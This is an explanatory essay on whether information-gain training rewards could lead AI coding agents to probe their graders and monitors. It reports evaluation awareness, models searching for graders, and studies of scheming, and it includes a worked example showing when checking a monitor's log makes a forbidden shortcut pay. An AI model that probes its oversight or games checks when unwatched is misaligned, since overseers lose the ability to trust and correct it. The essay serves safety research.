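# Whether information-gain training teaches AI agents to probe their own training and oversight

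## The question and the training setting behind it

A language model is a program that has learned to predict and write text. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands and edit code. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a payment program. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone. It reads the code, runs the program a few times, changes some lines and submits the result. A grader then scores the submission, usually by running tests that the agent may or may not have seen. A monitor, which can be a person or a second model, may also read the agent's commands and written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. After thousands of such tasks, the developer deploys the agent. It then fixes bugs in programs that move real money, with no grader and perhaps no monitor.

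An agent's oversight situation includes how the grader works, whether a monitor is reading, and whether the current task is training, a test or real use. Developers don't normally aim to teach agents these facts. But some now reward agents for reducing their own uncertainty, because this makes them ask better questions and search more efficiently. An agent that has developed a strong habit of finding things out might also investigate its own oversight.

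### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

Developers train agents like this one by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given everything it has seen so far. The environment includes everything that responds to the agent's actions, such as the file system, a search engine, a user, or a model simulating a user.

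In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, for example, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play Twenty Questions. The agent asks yes/no questions about a secret word, and a second model answers. The agent earns a reward if it names the word within twenty turns and scores zero otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which comes once, at the end, and depends only on success.

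Outcome rewards reveal little about the individual steps in an attempt. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, runs several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. The standard version then gives the same credit to every piece of text the agent wrote during an attempt, so a useful search and a pointless one count equally if they happened in the same attempt.

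Comparing attempts doesn't always help. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at one question, one with a precise search that finds the right document and one with a vague search that returns mostly junk. If both end in the same answer, they earn the same reward. And if every attempt in the group fails, all the scores match and the agent learns almost nothing. This happens most on hard questions and early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

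*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the lost information. The question is which dynasty the father of Burma's 1171–1174 monarch belonged to. One search found two of the three facts needed: the monarch was Naratheinkha, and a king called Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. It did not find that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. An agent that stops there and answers wrongly scores zero, the same as an agent that found nothing.

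The same thing happens when only the user has the missing information. A request such as "book me a flight next week" leaves out the dates, the departure airport and the budget. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *InfoPO* that an agent can ask for the right details, then get the booking wrong and receive no credit for its questions.

So there is an ordinary reason to reward progress during a task, and doing so improves results. Trained with a reward for each turn that raised its belief in the secret word, the larger of Auzina and colleagues' two models found 33.7% of the words in a held-out test set, compared with 24.4% for the same model trained by standard GRPO. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model more than a hundred times the size, found about 14%. Huang and colleagues got a smaller gain on question answering, from 51.3 to 54.3 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the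 correct answer. Their reward counts pieces of evidence retrieved and doesn't directly measure uncertainty, so their result supports mid-task rewards in general more than information gain in particular. Their training mostly changed how the agent searched, since it retrieved more evidence but was about as good as before at turning a given amount of evidence into an answer.

### Noticing, reasoning and probing

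Situational awareness is the usual name for a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself.

They explain the last condition with the example of an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication but doesn't take any because he doesn't know he is Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know everything about safety tests and not use that knowledge. The term "situational awareness" does not imply consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats it as something to test through behaviour and warns against confusing it with awareness in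 the philosophical sense.

Evaluation awareness is narrower and means that the model recognises that someone is testing it. Fortune (2025) reported that during a test for political flattery, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators "I think you're testing me" and asked them to be honest about it. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer in about 13% of cases.

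People discussing these behaviours often run together things that a model can do separately. The coding agent might notice that the customers in its payment database have names like "Test User 4". It might reason about this, writing in its scratch notes that hidden tests probably exist and would catch a shortcut. Or it might probe: list the folders outside its project to look for the grading script, or try a harmless forbidden command to see whether anything blocks it. Probing means acting in order to learn about the oversight situation. The other two need no action at all. (Sonnet 4.5's remark to its evaluators is a borderline case, since it partly invites them to confirm the guess.)

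There is decent evidence that language models can detect that they are being tested without mentioning it in their answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a simple linear measurement of internal activity in six openly available models to distinguish test prompts from real user conversations better than chance. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in style, so some of that separation may reflect style rather than whether a prompt is a test. Yet when the same models answered questions from an honesty test, a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would show such a sign, with correlations below 0.19.

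Reasoning and probing can also occur together. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. It reports that during one training run, a model increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

### The argument in four premises

The case that information-gain training teaches probing rests on four claims.

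1. Relevance: facts about the oversight situation earn the information-gain reward.
2. Transfer: a habit of reducing uncertainty about questions someone assigned extends to questions nobody assigned.
3. Action: the habit shows up as probing, and not only as better knowledge.
4. Attribution: the information-gain reward adds something that outcome rewards and pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, do not already supply.

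Whether information-gain training could reward an agent for probing its oversight depends on the target, the quantity about which the reward measures uncertainty. In Twenty Questions, the target is the secret word. Discovering that a monitor is reading the transcript doesn't make any word more likely to be the secret one, so it should get no reward. Finding a file that lists the secret words would get a large one. Kong and colleagues instead reward feedback that changes what the agent does next. In principle, that includes a fact about the grader if the agent acts on it, although in their own checks the high rewards clustered on steps relevant to the task.

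If training doesn't reward an agent for learning about its oversight, the argument that it will learn to probe that oversight depends on transfer from other tasks. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) divide research into finding answers to given questions and coming up with good questions, and argue that developers have worked mostly on the first. In their view, current agents do not explore out of curiosity. If they are right, an agent trained to answer given questions could become excellent at that without becoming curious about its grader.

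*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long philosophical report on deceptive AI, offers considerations on both sides. If training rewards collecting gold coins in a world where coins are the only gold objects, a model that wants gold things in general will score just as well as one that wants coins. Similarly, if the only uncertainties in training are the assigned ones, a model with a general appetite for finding things out will earn as much reward as one with only the narrow skill of resolving those uncertainties.

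But Carlsmith also considers a model trained to help with science, and thinks it fairly unlikely to end up with a general "curiosity drive" if training pushes hard for maximum reward, because following its curiosity would sometimes distract it from helping. This objection partly applies here, because Auzina and colleagues give their agent a small penalty for extra turns, and inspecting the grader uses turns. The general habit survives only where detours incur little penalty or sometimes increase reward.

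Agents often fail to use helpful things they find, which is a problem for the action premise. In the experiments in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026), agents working on a set of command-line tasks came across complete solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. On a second benchmark, agents read documentation for a command that returns the whole solution in more than 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some of this may not be inattention, since an agent might leave a solution alone because using it looks like cheating. Engländer interprets it as a lack of environmental curiosity, the tendency to investigate unexpected but relevant things. Even on that interpretation, training could plausibly narrow the gap, because it varied with the agent's training data, as well as with its tools and the amount of computation it could use while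 working.

Evidence that an agent probes its training or oversight does not by itself show that information-gain training caused the probing. Pretraining text already includes papers and code describing how developers test models. Heidari and colleagues found that one family of models distinguished internally between tests and real use after pretraining alone, and that later training sharpened the distinction. Outcome rewards can also encourage probing. If hidden tests decide the coding agent's score, knowing what those tests check can help it score higher, even without a separate reward for information. OpenAI saw reasoning about oversight grow during reinforcement learning aimed at general capabilities. To settle the matter, researchers could compare two agents with the same starting model, tasks and outcome reward, adding the information-gain reward for only one of them.

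The argument depends on some premises more than others. Relevance and transfer can partly substitute for each other, since training could reward probing directly or produce it as a side effect of a broader habit. Action and attribution are both necessary. An agent that knows more about its overseers but never seeks out information about them is not probing, and if agents probe just as much without the extra reward, the extra reward is not the cause.

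### Why it matters, and why knowing is not misconduct

The main reason to care is scheming, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals the developers did not intend. A scheming model may look cooperative while someone monitors or tests it, then pursue its own aims when it is unlikely to get caught. For the coding agent, that could mean writing clean code in every test and adding a back door to the payment program once nobody is reviewing its work. The model therefore has to tell whether it is being monitored or tested. It gets caught if it fails to notice oversight, and it behaves well for no benefit to itself if it assumes oversight that isn't there.

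In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) show what training can do once a model has that knowledge. They built a model to have the goal of helping as many users as possible over time, to value its continued operation as a means to that goal, and to know the consequences of oversight and deployment. They then trained it with a reward that scored only task quality and compliance with policy. Scheming increased in all three training environments and carried over from one to another. The reward didn't give credit for scheming, but it couldn't distinguish a model that always behaved well from one that did so only when watched. They gave this model its knowledge of oversight, but an ordinary agent would have to acquire it, and probing is one way it might do so.

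It is not entirely clear how much a model must know to scheme. Carlsmith notes that a model could decide, without knowing who trained it or when, that performing well now and gaining power later is a good bet. A model needs very little information to go along with training for this reason, but it needs more to choose when to stop, and information about graders and monitors would be valuable for that choice.

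Situational awareness is not in itself misbehaviour. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot butler, which has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and what time it is to arrange appointments. A software assistant also needs to know whose computer it is using and what its actions will affect. Carlsmith thinks coding may need less situational awareness, and suggests trying to avoid it where a task allows. OpenAI likewise states that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm", but calls it a prerequisite for getting around safeguards that depend on monitoring or training.

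A model that knows it is being tested can spoil the test even if it isn't plotting anything, because evaluators want to know how it behaves the rest of the time. Anthropic's own report on Sonnet 4.5, as quoted by Transformer, says the model generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test. Berglund and colleagues warn that safety tests could fail without anyone noticing if a model passes because it knows what the test is for. However, a coding agent that asks whether a database is live before deleting a table is also finding out whether it is in a sandbox or in deployment, and a careful engineer would ask the same question.

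## What an information-gain reward measures

Suppose the coding agent knows the bug in the payment program is in file A or file B, and thinks there is a 90% chance it is in A. The agent then runs a test. An information-gain reward measures how much the agent learned from the result. The size of the reward depends on how the developer scores uncertainty and on what the uncertainty is about.

### Entropy and information gain

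The usual score is entropy. If p stands for the probability of each possibility, entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over all the possibilities. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, and natural logarithms give one in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. Two equally likely files have an entropy of 1 bit. At 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

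Realized information gain is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. Expected information gain is the average realized gain over the results the agent might see, weighted by their probability. The agent can calculate the expected gain before it acts.

Suppose instead that the test is slightly unreliable: it always fails if the bug is in B, but it also fails one time in nine if the bug is in A. It will pass 80% of the time. A pass proves that the bug is in A, so entropy drops to zero and the realized gain is 0.47 bits. In the other 20% of cases, the test fails and the two explanations become equally likely. The agent goes from fairly confident to completely unsure, and the realized gain is −0.53 bits. The expected gain is 0.27 bits, so the test was worth running.

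An ideal Bayesian reasoner, meaning one that updates its probabilities exactly by the rules of probability, can have a negative realized gain but never a negative expected gain. Its current probability for file A must equal the average of the probabilities it might hold after the test, weighted by how likely each result is, which here is 80% × 100% plus 20% × 50%, or 90%. If it expected a different average, it should already have changed its current probability to match. The entropy of an average of several beliefs is never less than the average of their entropies. The expected entropy after the test therefore can't exceed the entropy before it, and the two are equal only if the result is independent of where the bug is.

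Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, prove this for ideal updating but note that language models are not ideal reasoners. A misleading document can leave a model more confused, and they regard the resulting negative reward as a useful penalty. That view is harder to accept in the case of the unreliable test, where even an ideal reasoner loses reward after a result that correctly makes it less sure.

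Researchers also use two other scores. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the agent's beliefs moved, in whatever direction, and is never negative. The other score is the rise in the log-probability that the agent gives to the truth, which someone has to know in order to compute it. Applied to the same test, the three scores look like this, in bits:

| Result | How often | Fall in entropy | KL | Rise in log-probability of the truth |
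|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, bug in A | 80% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fails, bug in A | 10% | −0.53 | 0.74 | −0.85 |
| Fails, bug in B | 10% | −0.53 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The scores agree on average because the agent's probabilities match how often things really happen, but they differ a lot for individual results. When a test fails, the agent loses reward under entropy and gets a good reward under KL. Under the last score, it gets a large reward if the bug is in B and a penalty if the failure was a fluke.

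Falls in entropy also add up. If an agent's entropy goes from 6 bits to 4, up to 5 and then down to 0, its gains are 2, −1 and 5, which sum to the 6 bits it started with. *EnvLunch* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models to interact with an environment, includes a test that illustrates this. The model queries a database whose contents could be any of 64 hidden tables, and after each query the researchers discard every table that would have given a different result. If the 64 tables are equally likely, the uncertainty is 6 bits, and no series of queries can earn more than that. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the method removed substantially more uncertainty than one trained by a rival method in about the same number of actions, so it must have chosen better queries.

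The fixed total prevents some obvious cheating. An agent can't get more reward by splitting one discovery into ten small ones, or by forgetting something and learning it again, because forgetting lowers the reward by as much as relearning raises it. The rise in log-probability of the truth has the same property, but KL doesn't, because an agent whose beliefs swing back and forth gets a positive score for every swing.

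### Why noise is not information

Information gain is easy to confuse with two older exploration rewards, neither of which depends on whether the agent learned anything. A novelty reward is higher in situations the agent has rarely or never seen, and a prediction-error reward is higher for outcomes the agent predicted badly.

The standard counterexample is a television showing static. Every frame is new and watching never makes the next one predictable, so an agent with either reward can watch the screen indefinitely. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) attributes the failure to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. The coding agent could have the same problem with a log file that prints a random session number on every line.

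*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports a test of this in a maze containing a television that changed channel at random when the agent took an action. Agents with a prediction-error reward learned much more slowly with the television there, though some eventually reached the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) used a cleaner version. Each cell in one half of a 30-by-30 grid always showed the same pattern of pixels, while each cell in the other half showed fresh random pixels on every visit. An agent had 35,000 steps to learn to predict the fixed patterns. When it wandered at random, its average error at the end was 2.35. With the prediction-error reward, the error was 7.11, because within a few thousand steps the agent was spending practically all its time among the random pixels. Rewarding it for visiting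 rarely visited cells left an error of 5.59, also worse than wandering.

A different novelty bonus did slightly better than wandering when it used the agent's location (2.22) and much worse when it used the pixels (6.84). The best result without inside knowledge of the noise, 1.86, came from Bhaskara and Wang's reward, which is the current prediction error minus an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited practice. For static, that difference shrinks to about zero. The test used a very simple world with no obstacles, where wandering works unusually well, but the rewards still produced different results. Hou and colleagues instead reward improvement in prediction, and prove under simplifying assumptions that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

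A reward's name doesn't always describe what it measures. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes its reward as information gain, but in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the method tests only for novelty, by checking whether the latest observation exactly matches an earlier one. This works in ALFWorld because the game draws its messages from a fixed set, so the agent sees new text only by reaching a new state. A coding agent could pass the same check by printing random numbers.

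Removing noise still leaves many facts that are learnable but useless. A payment program has thousands of them, from the order of its imports to the spelling in its comments. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this problem the "curse of curiosity", in which an agent that gathers information about its environment indiscriminately may spend its whole lifetime on things that don't matter. A useful information reward therefore has to measure information about something in particular.

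### The die that pays forever

An agent can keep earning even a proper information-gain reward indefinitely if the reward's target keeps changing. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a fair die. Before the agent looks at a throw, the six faces are equally likely, so the entropy is ln 6, or about 1.79 nats. Looking reduces the entropy to zero, which earns the agent 1.79 nats, and it can earn the same amount with every new throw. After a hundred throws it has earned 179 nats, but it knows nothing new except the last face it saw. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy".

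If six test files seem equally likely to be the one a grader runs, finding out which it is also yields ln 6 nats, but only once. Reading the grading script a second time yields nothing, because no uncertainty is left.

The total described earlier is fixed only when the target stays the same. Each throw of the die creates ln 6 nats of new uncertainty, and if the reward subtracted that increase, throwing and looking would cancel out. Belikov's formula compares the agent's beliefs just before and just after it looks. The die has already landed by then, so the formula rewards the drop in uncertainty without subtracting the earlier rise.

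The target can also be the die's odds rather than its current face. An agent that starts out unsure whether the die is loaded learns a lot from the first few throws and less and less from later ones. Once it knows that the die is fair, it learns nothing more about the odds. The same die can therefore yield reward forever or hardly any, depending on whether the developer chose its current face or its odds as the target. Belikov doubts that a better reward formula can prevent camping, and suggests limiting the agent's energy instead, so that it has to move on. For a language-model agent, a cap on the number of turns would have a similar effect.

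### What developers choose as the target

**How the environment behaves.** Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, applied information gain to simulated robots and other control problems, well before anyone trained language-model agents this way. Their agent has a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Instead of one fixed value for each of the network's weights, the agent keeps a probability distribution over values, which represents how unsure it is about the way its world works. After an observation it updates the distribution and receives

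total reward = task reward + η × KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

where η is a number that sets how strongly the agent explores. Exact updating is usually intractable, so Houthooft and colleagues use an approximation. They tested the method on tasks where reward is rare, such as one where a car scores only when it escapes from a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and VIME did significantly better. As the network learns to predict its world, new observations stop moving its beliefs and the raw bonus fades. This target is very broad, because it includes anything that affects how the environment responds to the agent.

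**The hidden state of the environment.** A developer can instead reward the agent for learning about particular unknowns. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) concerns a game played over several matches, in which the agent doesn't know some of the game's settings or where certain relics are. The agent's bonus is the fall in entropy about those settings and locations. The bonus shrinks from match to match, so that the agent explores early on and later uses what it has learned.

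Search agents usually train on questions with known correct answers. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents IGPO, a method that uses the correct answer to score every turn.

1. Before the agent searches, the training program feeds the correct answer through the model and records how probable the model finds it. It takes the logarithm of the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages over the answer.
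2. The agent thinks, runs a search and reads the results.
3. The program repeats the measurement with the new text in view. The turn's reward is the new average minus the old one.
4. The last turn, in which the agent gives its own answer, earns an outcome reward for how well its words overlap with the correct ones.
5. The program rescales the two kinds of reward separately across a group of attempts at the same question, then credits each turn with its own reward plus a discounted share of later ones.

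Suppose the correct answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 5%. A good search raises that to 20%, for a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39. A confusing search then lowers it to 10%, for a reward of −0.69. The two rewards add up to ln 2, the same as the reward for a single step from 5% to 10%. After the rescaling and discounting in step 5, the rewards used in training no longer add up so exactly. In Twenty Questions, Auzina and colleagues also reward the model when its belief in a known answer grows.

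*InfoMem* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that reads a long text in chunks and keeps notes. It compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the final notes, and gives the bonus only to attempts that ended in the correct answer.

Without a known answer, a developer can still measure how much a model's own answers differ in meaning. Different words can express the same answer, as with "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", so Hu and colleagues group answers by meaning. They have the model write 12 answers without the search results and 12 with them, and a second model checks which answers imply each other. Those that do go into one group. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives a distribution over meanings. If a search lowers the entropy of that distribution, the model has become more certain of its answer.

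But the model may have become more certain of something false. If a misleading page convinces it that a band formed in the wrong city, entropy falls and the reward is positive. Hu and colleagues recognise this problem and instead reward the rise in log-probability of the group that matches the correct answer, so in practice the reward again depends on a known answer. Their smaller model averaged 34.6% across seven question-answering benchmarks with this reward and 29.9% without it, but the average dropped to 32.0% at the highest reward weight they tried.

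**What the user wants.** *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask a customer questions when a request to a customer-service agent is missing details. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the customer's true goal after the question and answer. If the model doesn't ask, the log-probability stays the same and the reward is zero.

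In training, a simulated customer answers the model's questions. If the customer reveals its whole goal in response to any question, a vague question earns as much reward as a good one, and the model learns to exploit this. Deng and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter simulator that reveals details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

They also tested whether the "before" measurement matters. One version of the reward dropped it and rewarded the model only for how probable the true goal was after the exchange. With that reward, the agent completed 12.8% of tasks, fewer than the 15.4% it completed with nobody asking questions. With the full reward, it completed 17.8%, and the model asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 for the untrained model. These are small differences on a small test (115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, averaged over three runs), but they fit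 the theory, which treats information gain as a change in belief rather than a level of confidence.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) extends this reward so that its target depends on where the agent seeks information. The target is the user's goal when the agent questions the user, and the next action in a reference solution when it checks something in the environment.

**What the agent does next.** Kong and colleagues compute their reward without needing a correct answer. After the agent receives some feedback and acts, the training program measures how probable that action was. It then replaces the feedback with "No information found" and measures the probability of the same action again. The average difference in log-probability is the reward for whatever the agent did to get the feedback. Suppose a user replies "from Boston, under $400" and the agent then searches for cheap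 flights from Boston. That search would have been very unlikely without the reply, so the question that prompted the reply gets a high reward.

Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, which is the expected information gain about one from seeing the other. Their proof compares real feedback with an average over all the feedback the agent might have received, and the fixed placeholder stands in for that average. They also prove that success requires a minimum amount of this information. If a user could have any of 16 equally likely intentions, an agent that identifies the right one 90% of the time must collect at least 3.1 of the 4 bits available.

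An agent can earn the information reward for feedback that changes its behaviour for the worse, such as an error message that leads it to edit the wrong file. The outcome reward has to correct these errors. Kong and colleagues give the information reward less weight when some attempts at a task clearly score better than others, and the most weight when all the attempts score the same, which is also when the outcome reward can do least to correct them.

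### Who chooses what to investigate

In almost all of this work, a person or a dataset supplies the target. The agent decides where to search or what to ask, but the training program already contains the answer, the customer's goal or the list of unknowns. Kong and colleagues' reward is the loosest, since anything that changes the agent's next action counts, but a person still sets the task. The target does not carry over to deployment unless the developer keeps computing the reward there, though the agent keeps whatever habits the reward taught it.

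Amayuelas and colleagues propose five conditions that an agent should meet before anyone calls it curious:

1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, as opposed to measuring variety or uncertainty in its own output.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement survives after the original observations have dropped out of its context, the text that the model can currently see.
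5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious in a "task-driven" way, meaning it investigates a subject someone gave it. The fifth condition applies only to open-ended curiosity. Reading more text can improve a language model's predictions within a task, so Amayuelas and colleagues allow that an ordinary agent might meet the first two conditions, but they don't think this is enough for the third or fourth. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights between tasks, so it doesn't let the agent revise its predictions during one.

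They suggest testing for the third condition by offering an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the most informative one. The preference should then disappear when the researchers remove the information signal. This would be a good test for an agent trained with an information-gain reward, because higher scores on search questions don't show whether it values information beyond what the task needs.

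Amayuelas and colleagues find no current system that fully meets the fifth condition. AutoDiscovery comes closest. It chooses its own research questions without a stated goal, but only within datasets that people give it. Other well-known research agents, such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve, work on problems that humans framed. For systems whose workings aren't open to inspection, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

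An agent that studied its own oversight purely out of interest would show open-ended curiosity, which these training methods don't directly target. But an agent could also probe its oversight as part of an assigned task. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that current systems already set their own subgoals within such tasks. Looking for the grading script could be one of the coding agent's subgoals, even if the agent isn't curious in their sense.

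## When learning about a grader or monitor earns reward

We can use a small example to calculate when learning about a grader or monitor earns an information-gain reward, and when it is useful without one.

### Eight answers and a monitor

An agent must pick the correct answer from eight equally likely options. A monitor runs on half of all attempts, regardless of which answer is correct. Before it answers, the agent can ask a question that rules out half of the options, open the answer key, or check a log file that shows whether the monitor is on. Nobody penalises it for any of these.

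The agent starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the answer. If the target is the answer, the question earns 1 bit, the key earns 3 and the log earns nothing. If the target is the whole hidden state (the answer and the monitor's status), there are 16 equally likely possibilities, so the agent starts with 4 bits. The question and the key still earn 1 and 3 bits, but the log now earns 1 bit, the same as a good question about the task.

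The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do because it learns a fact before acting. Unlike the number of bits, it measures how useful the fact is. Suppose the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no information, the agent guesses and scores 1/8 on average. The question raises that average to 1/4, so its value is 1/8. The key guarantees a correct answer, so its value is 7/8. The log has no value because the agent would guess the same way whatever the log showed.

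Suppose the agent can also use a shortcut, a forbidden command that makes the grader accept any answer. The shortcut scores 1 if the monitor is off and −1 if it is on, because the monitor then catches the agent. An agent that doesn't know the monitor's status would average 0 with the shortcut, so it does better to guess, which averages 1/8. An agent that has checked the log can use the shortcut when the monitor is off and guess when it is on, which averages (1 + 1/8) / 2 = 0.5625. The log is now worth 0.5625 − 0.125 = 0.4375, more than three times as much as the question.

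| Action | Bits, answer as target | Bits, whole hidden state as target | Value without the shortcut | Value with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Open the answer key | 3 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Check the log | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4375 |

A reward that targets the answer therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to read the answer key and none to read the log. The agent earns reward for learning about the monitor only if the target is broad enough to include facts about it, or if the result of one of the agent's actions depends on those facts. The reward that Kong and colleagues use is an example of the second case, because it credits feedback for changing the agent's next action. Under that reward, an agent that uses the shortcut only when the monitor is off would earn 1 bit for reading the log. Without a shortcut, it would have no reason to act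 differently and would earn nothing.

The log's information about the monitor is also worth more when the agent is less likely to answer correctly without cheating. If that probability is p, the log is worth (1 − p) / 2. This is 0.375 after the agent asks one good question, and zero after it opens the key, because it can then get full marks without the shortcut.

The value of checking the log also depends on how often the monitor runs. If it runs on only 10% of attempts, an agent that can't see the log will take the shortcut and earn an average reward of 0.8, so checking first adds just 0.11. If it runs on 90% of attempts, checking adds 0.09, because the agent rarely finds an unmonitored attempt on which to take the shortcut. The value peaks at about 0.49 when the monitor runs on 44% of attempts, the rate at which an agent that can't see the log would earn the same average reward from guessing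 as from taking the shortcut.

In practice, the monitor's status is often related to the answer, contrary to what the example assumes. Suppose that when the monitor is on, the correct answer is among the first four 75% of the time, and when it is off, among the last four 75% of the time. The log then carries 0.19 bits of information about the answer, so reading it earns reward even when the reward is answer-targeted. A coding agent that recognises a well-known benchmark could similarly learn something about what kind of fix the tests expect. This exception is weak, and an agent that can open the answer key first has nothing left to learn about the answer.

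### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Developers usually add an information-gain reward to an outcome reward. There is a mathematical result that suggests a bonus of the right form can't change which policy is best, whatever its target. It is called potential-based shaping. The developer picks a score for each state the agent can be in, called the potential and written φ, and after each step pays

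bonus = γ φ(new state) − φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted bonuses are added up, the potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only −φ(starting state) remains, along with a final term that fades to zero if the task goes on long enough. The agent can't change where it started. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus, and the policy that was best before is still best.

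Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, apply this to a model that talks to users without knowing what type of person each one is. They rely on a theorem by Eck and colleagues, which extends shaping to agents that can't see everything and lets the potential be a function of the agent's beliefs. Some information-gain rewards then qualify as shaping. A reward for reducing entropy does, with negative entropy as the potential, and so does a reward for raising the log-probability of the truth, with that log-probability as the potential. A KL reward, which also rewards beliefs that swing back and forth, doesn't qualify.

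This supports a sceptical argument that a proper shaping bonus can't make probing worthwhile where it wasn't before. Suppose a developer does choose the whole hidden state as the target, so that reading the log earns 1 bit. With a proper shaping bonus, the agent loses that bit again by the end, so reading the log still gains it nothing overall if there is no shortcut. If there is a shortcut, reading the log was already worth 0.4375 under the outcome reward alone, and the bonus doesn't increase that. The bonus may still help an agent find good behaviour sooner. Wan and colleagues suggest that their own reward likewise only makes the best policy easier to learn.

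Their main experiment fits the theorem less well than they suggest. One model plays a teacher and another simulates a student, who either likes hands-on activities or prefers a more traditional style such as stories. A third model reads the conversation after every turn and estimates the probability of each preference. The teacher earns an outcome reward for the whole conversation, plus a bonus whenever the estimate for the student's true preference rises. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this teacher better at personalising its lessons than one trained without the bonus in 75% of comparisons. From about 10,000 training steps onwards, the teacher trained with the bonus was learning to bring up the student's preference in its first turn.

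But the outcome reward in this experiment didn't depend on the student's preference, and Wan and colleagues note that optimising it makes personalisation worse. If the bonus had only sped up learning, both teachers should have been moving towards the same behaviour, which doesn't involve finding out what the student likes.

The most likely explanation is that the bonus did change which policy was best. The theorem's final term vanishes only in a long, discounted task. These conversations end after a few turns and the bonus is not discounted, so the bonuses add up to the final probability of the true preference minus the initial one. A teacher that learns the preference therefore ends with a net bonus. Wan and colleagues also multiplied the bonus by nine before adding it to the outcome reward, and chose their final models from those that earned the most of it.

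A developer could close the gap by resetting the potential to the same value at the end of every task, regardless of what the agent has learned, so that the last step cancels the information-gain reward from the earlier steps. Without the reset, an agent in the eight-answer example whose target is the whole hidden state earns 1 bit more reward if it reads the log.

The form of the bonus matters in the way the theory predicts. When Wan and colleagues rewarded the teacher for the accuracy of the estimate at each turn, rather than for its improvement, the teacher learned to drag conversations out because every extra turn earned the reward again. The judge preferred conversations from a teacher rewarded for the rise in log-probability over that teacher's in 81% of comparisons. On conversation quality, the log-probability teacher also beat a teacher trained with no bonus in 57.5% of comparisons,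 but a teacher rewarded for the rise in plain probability lost to the no-bonus teacher about 60% of the time.

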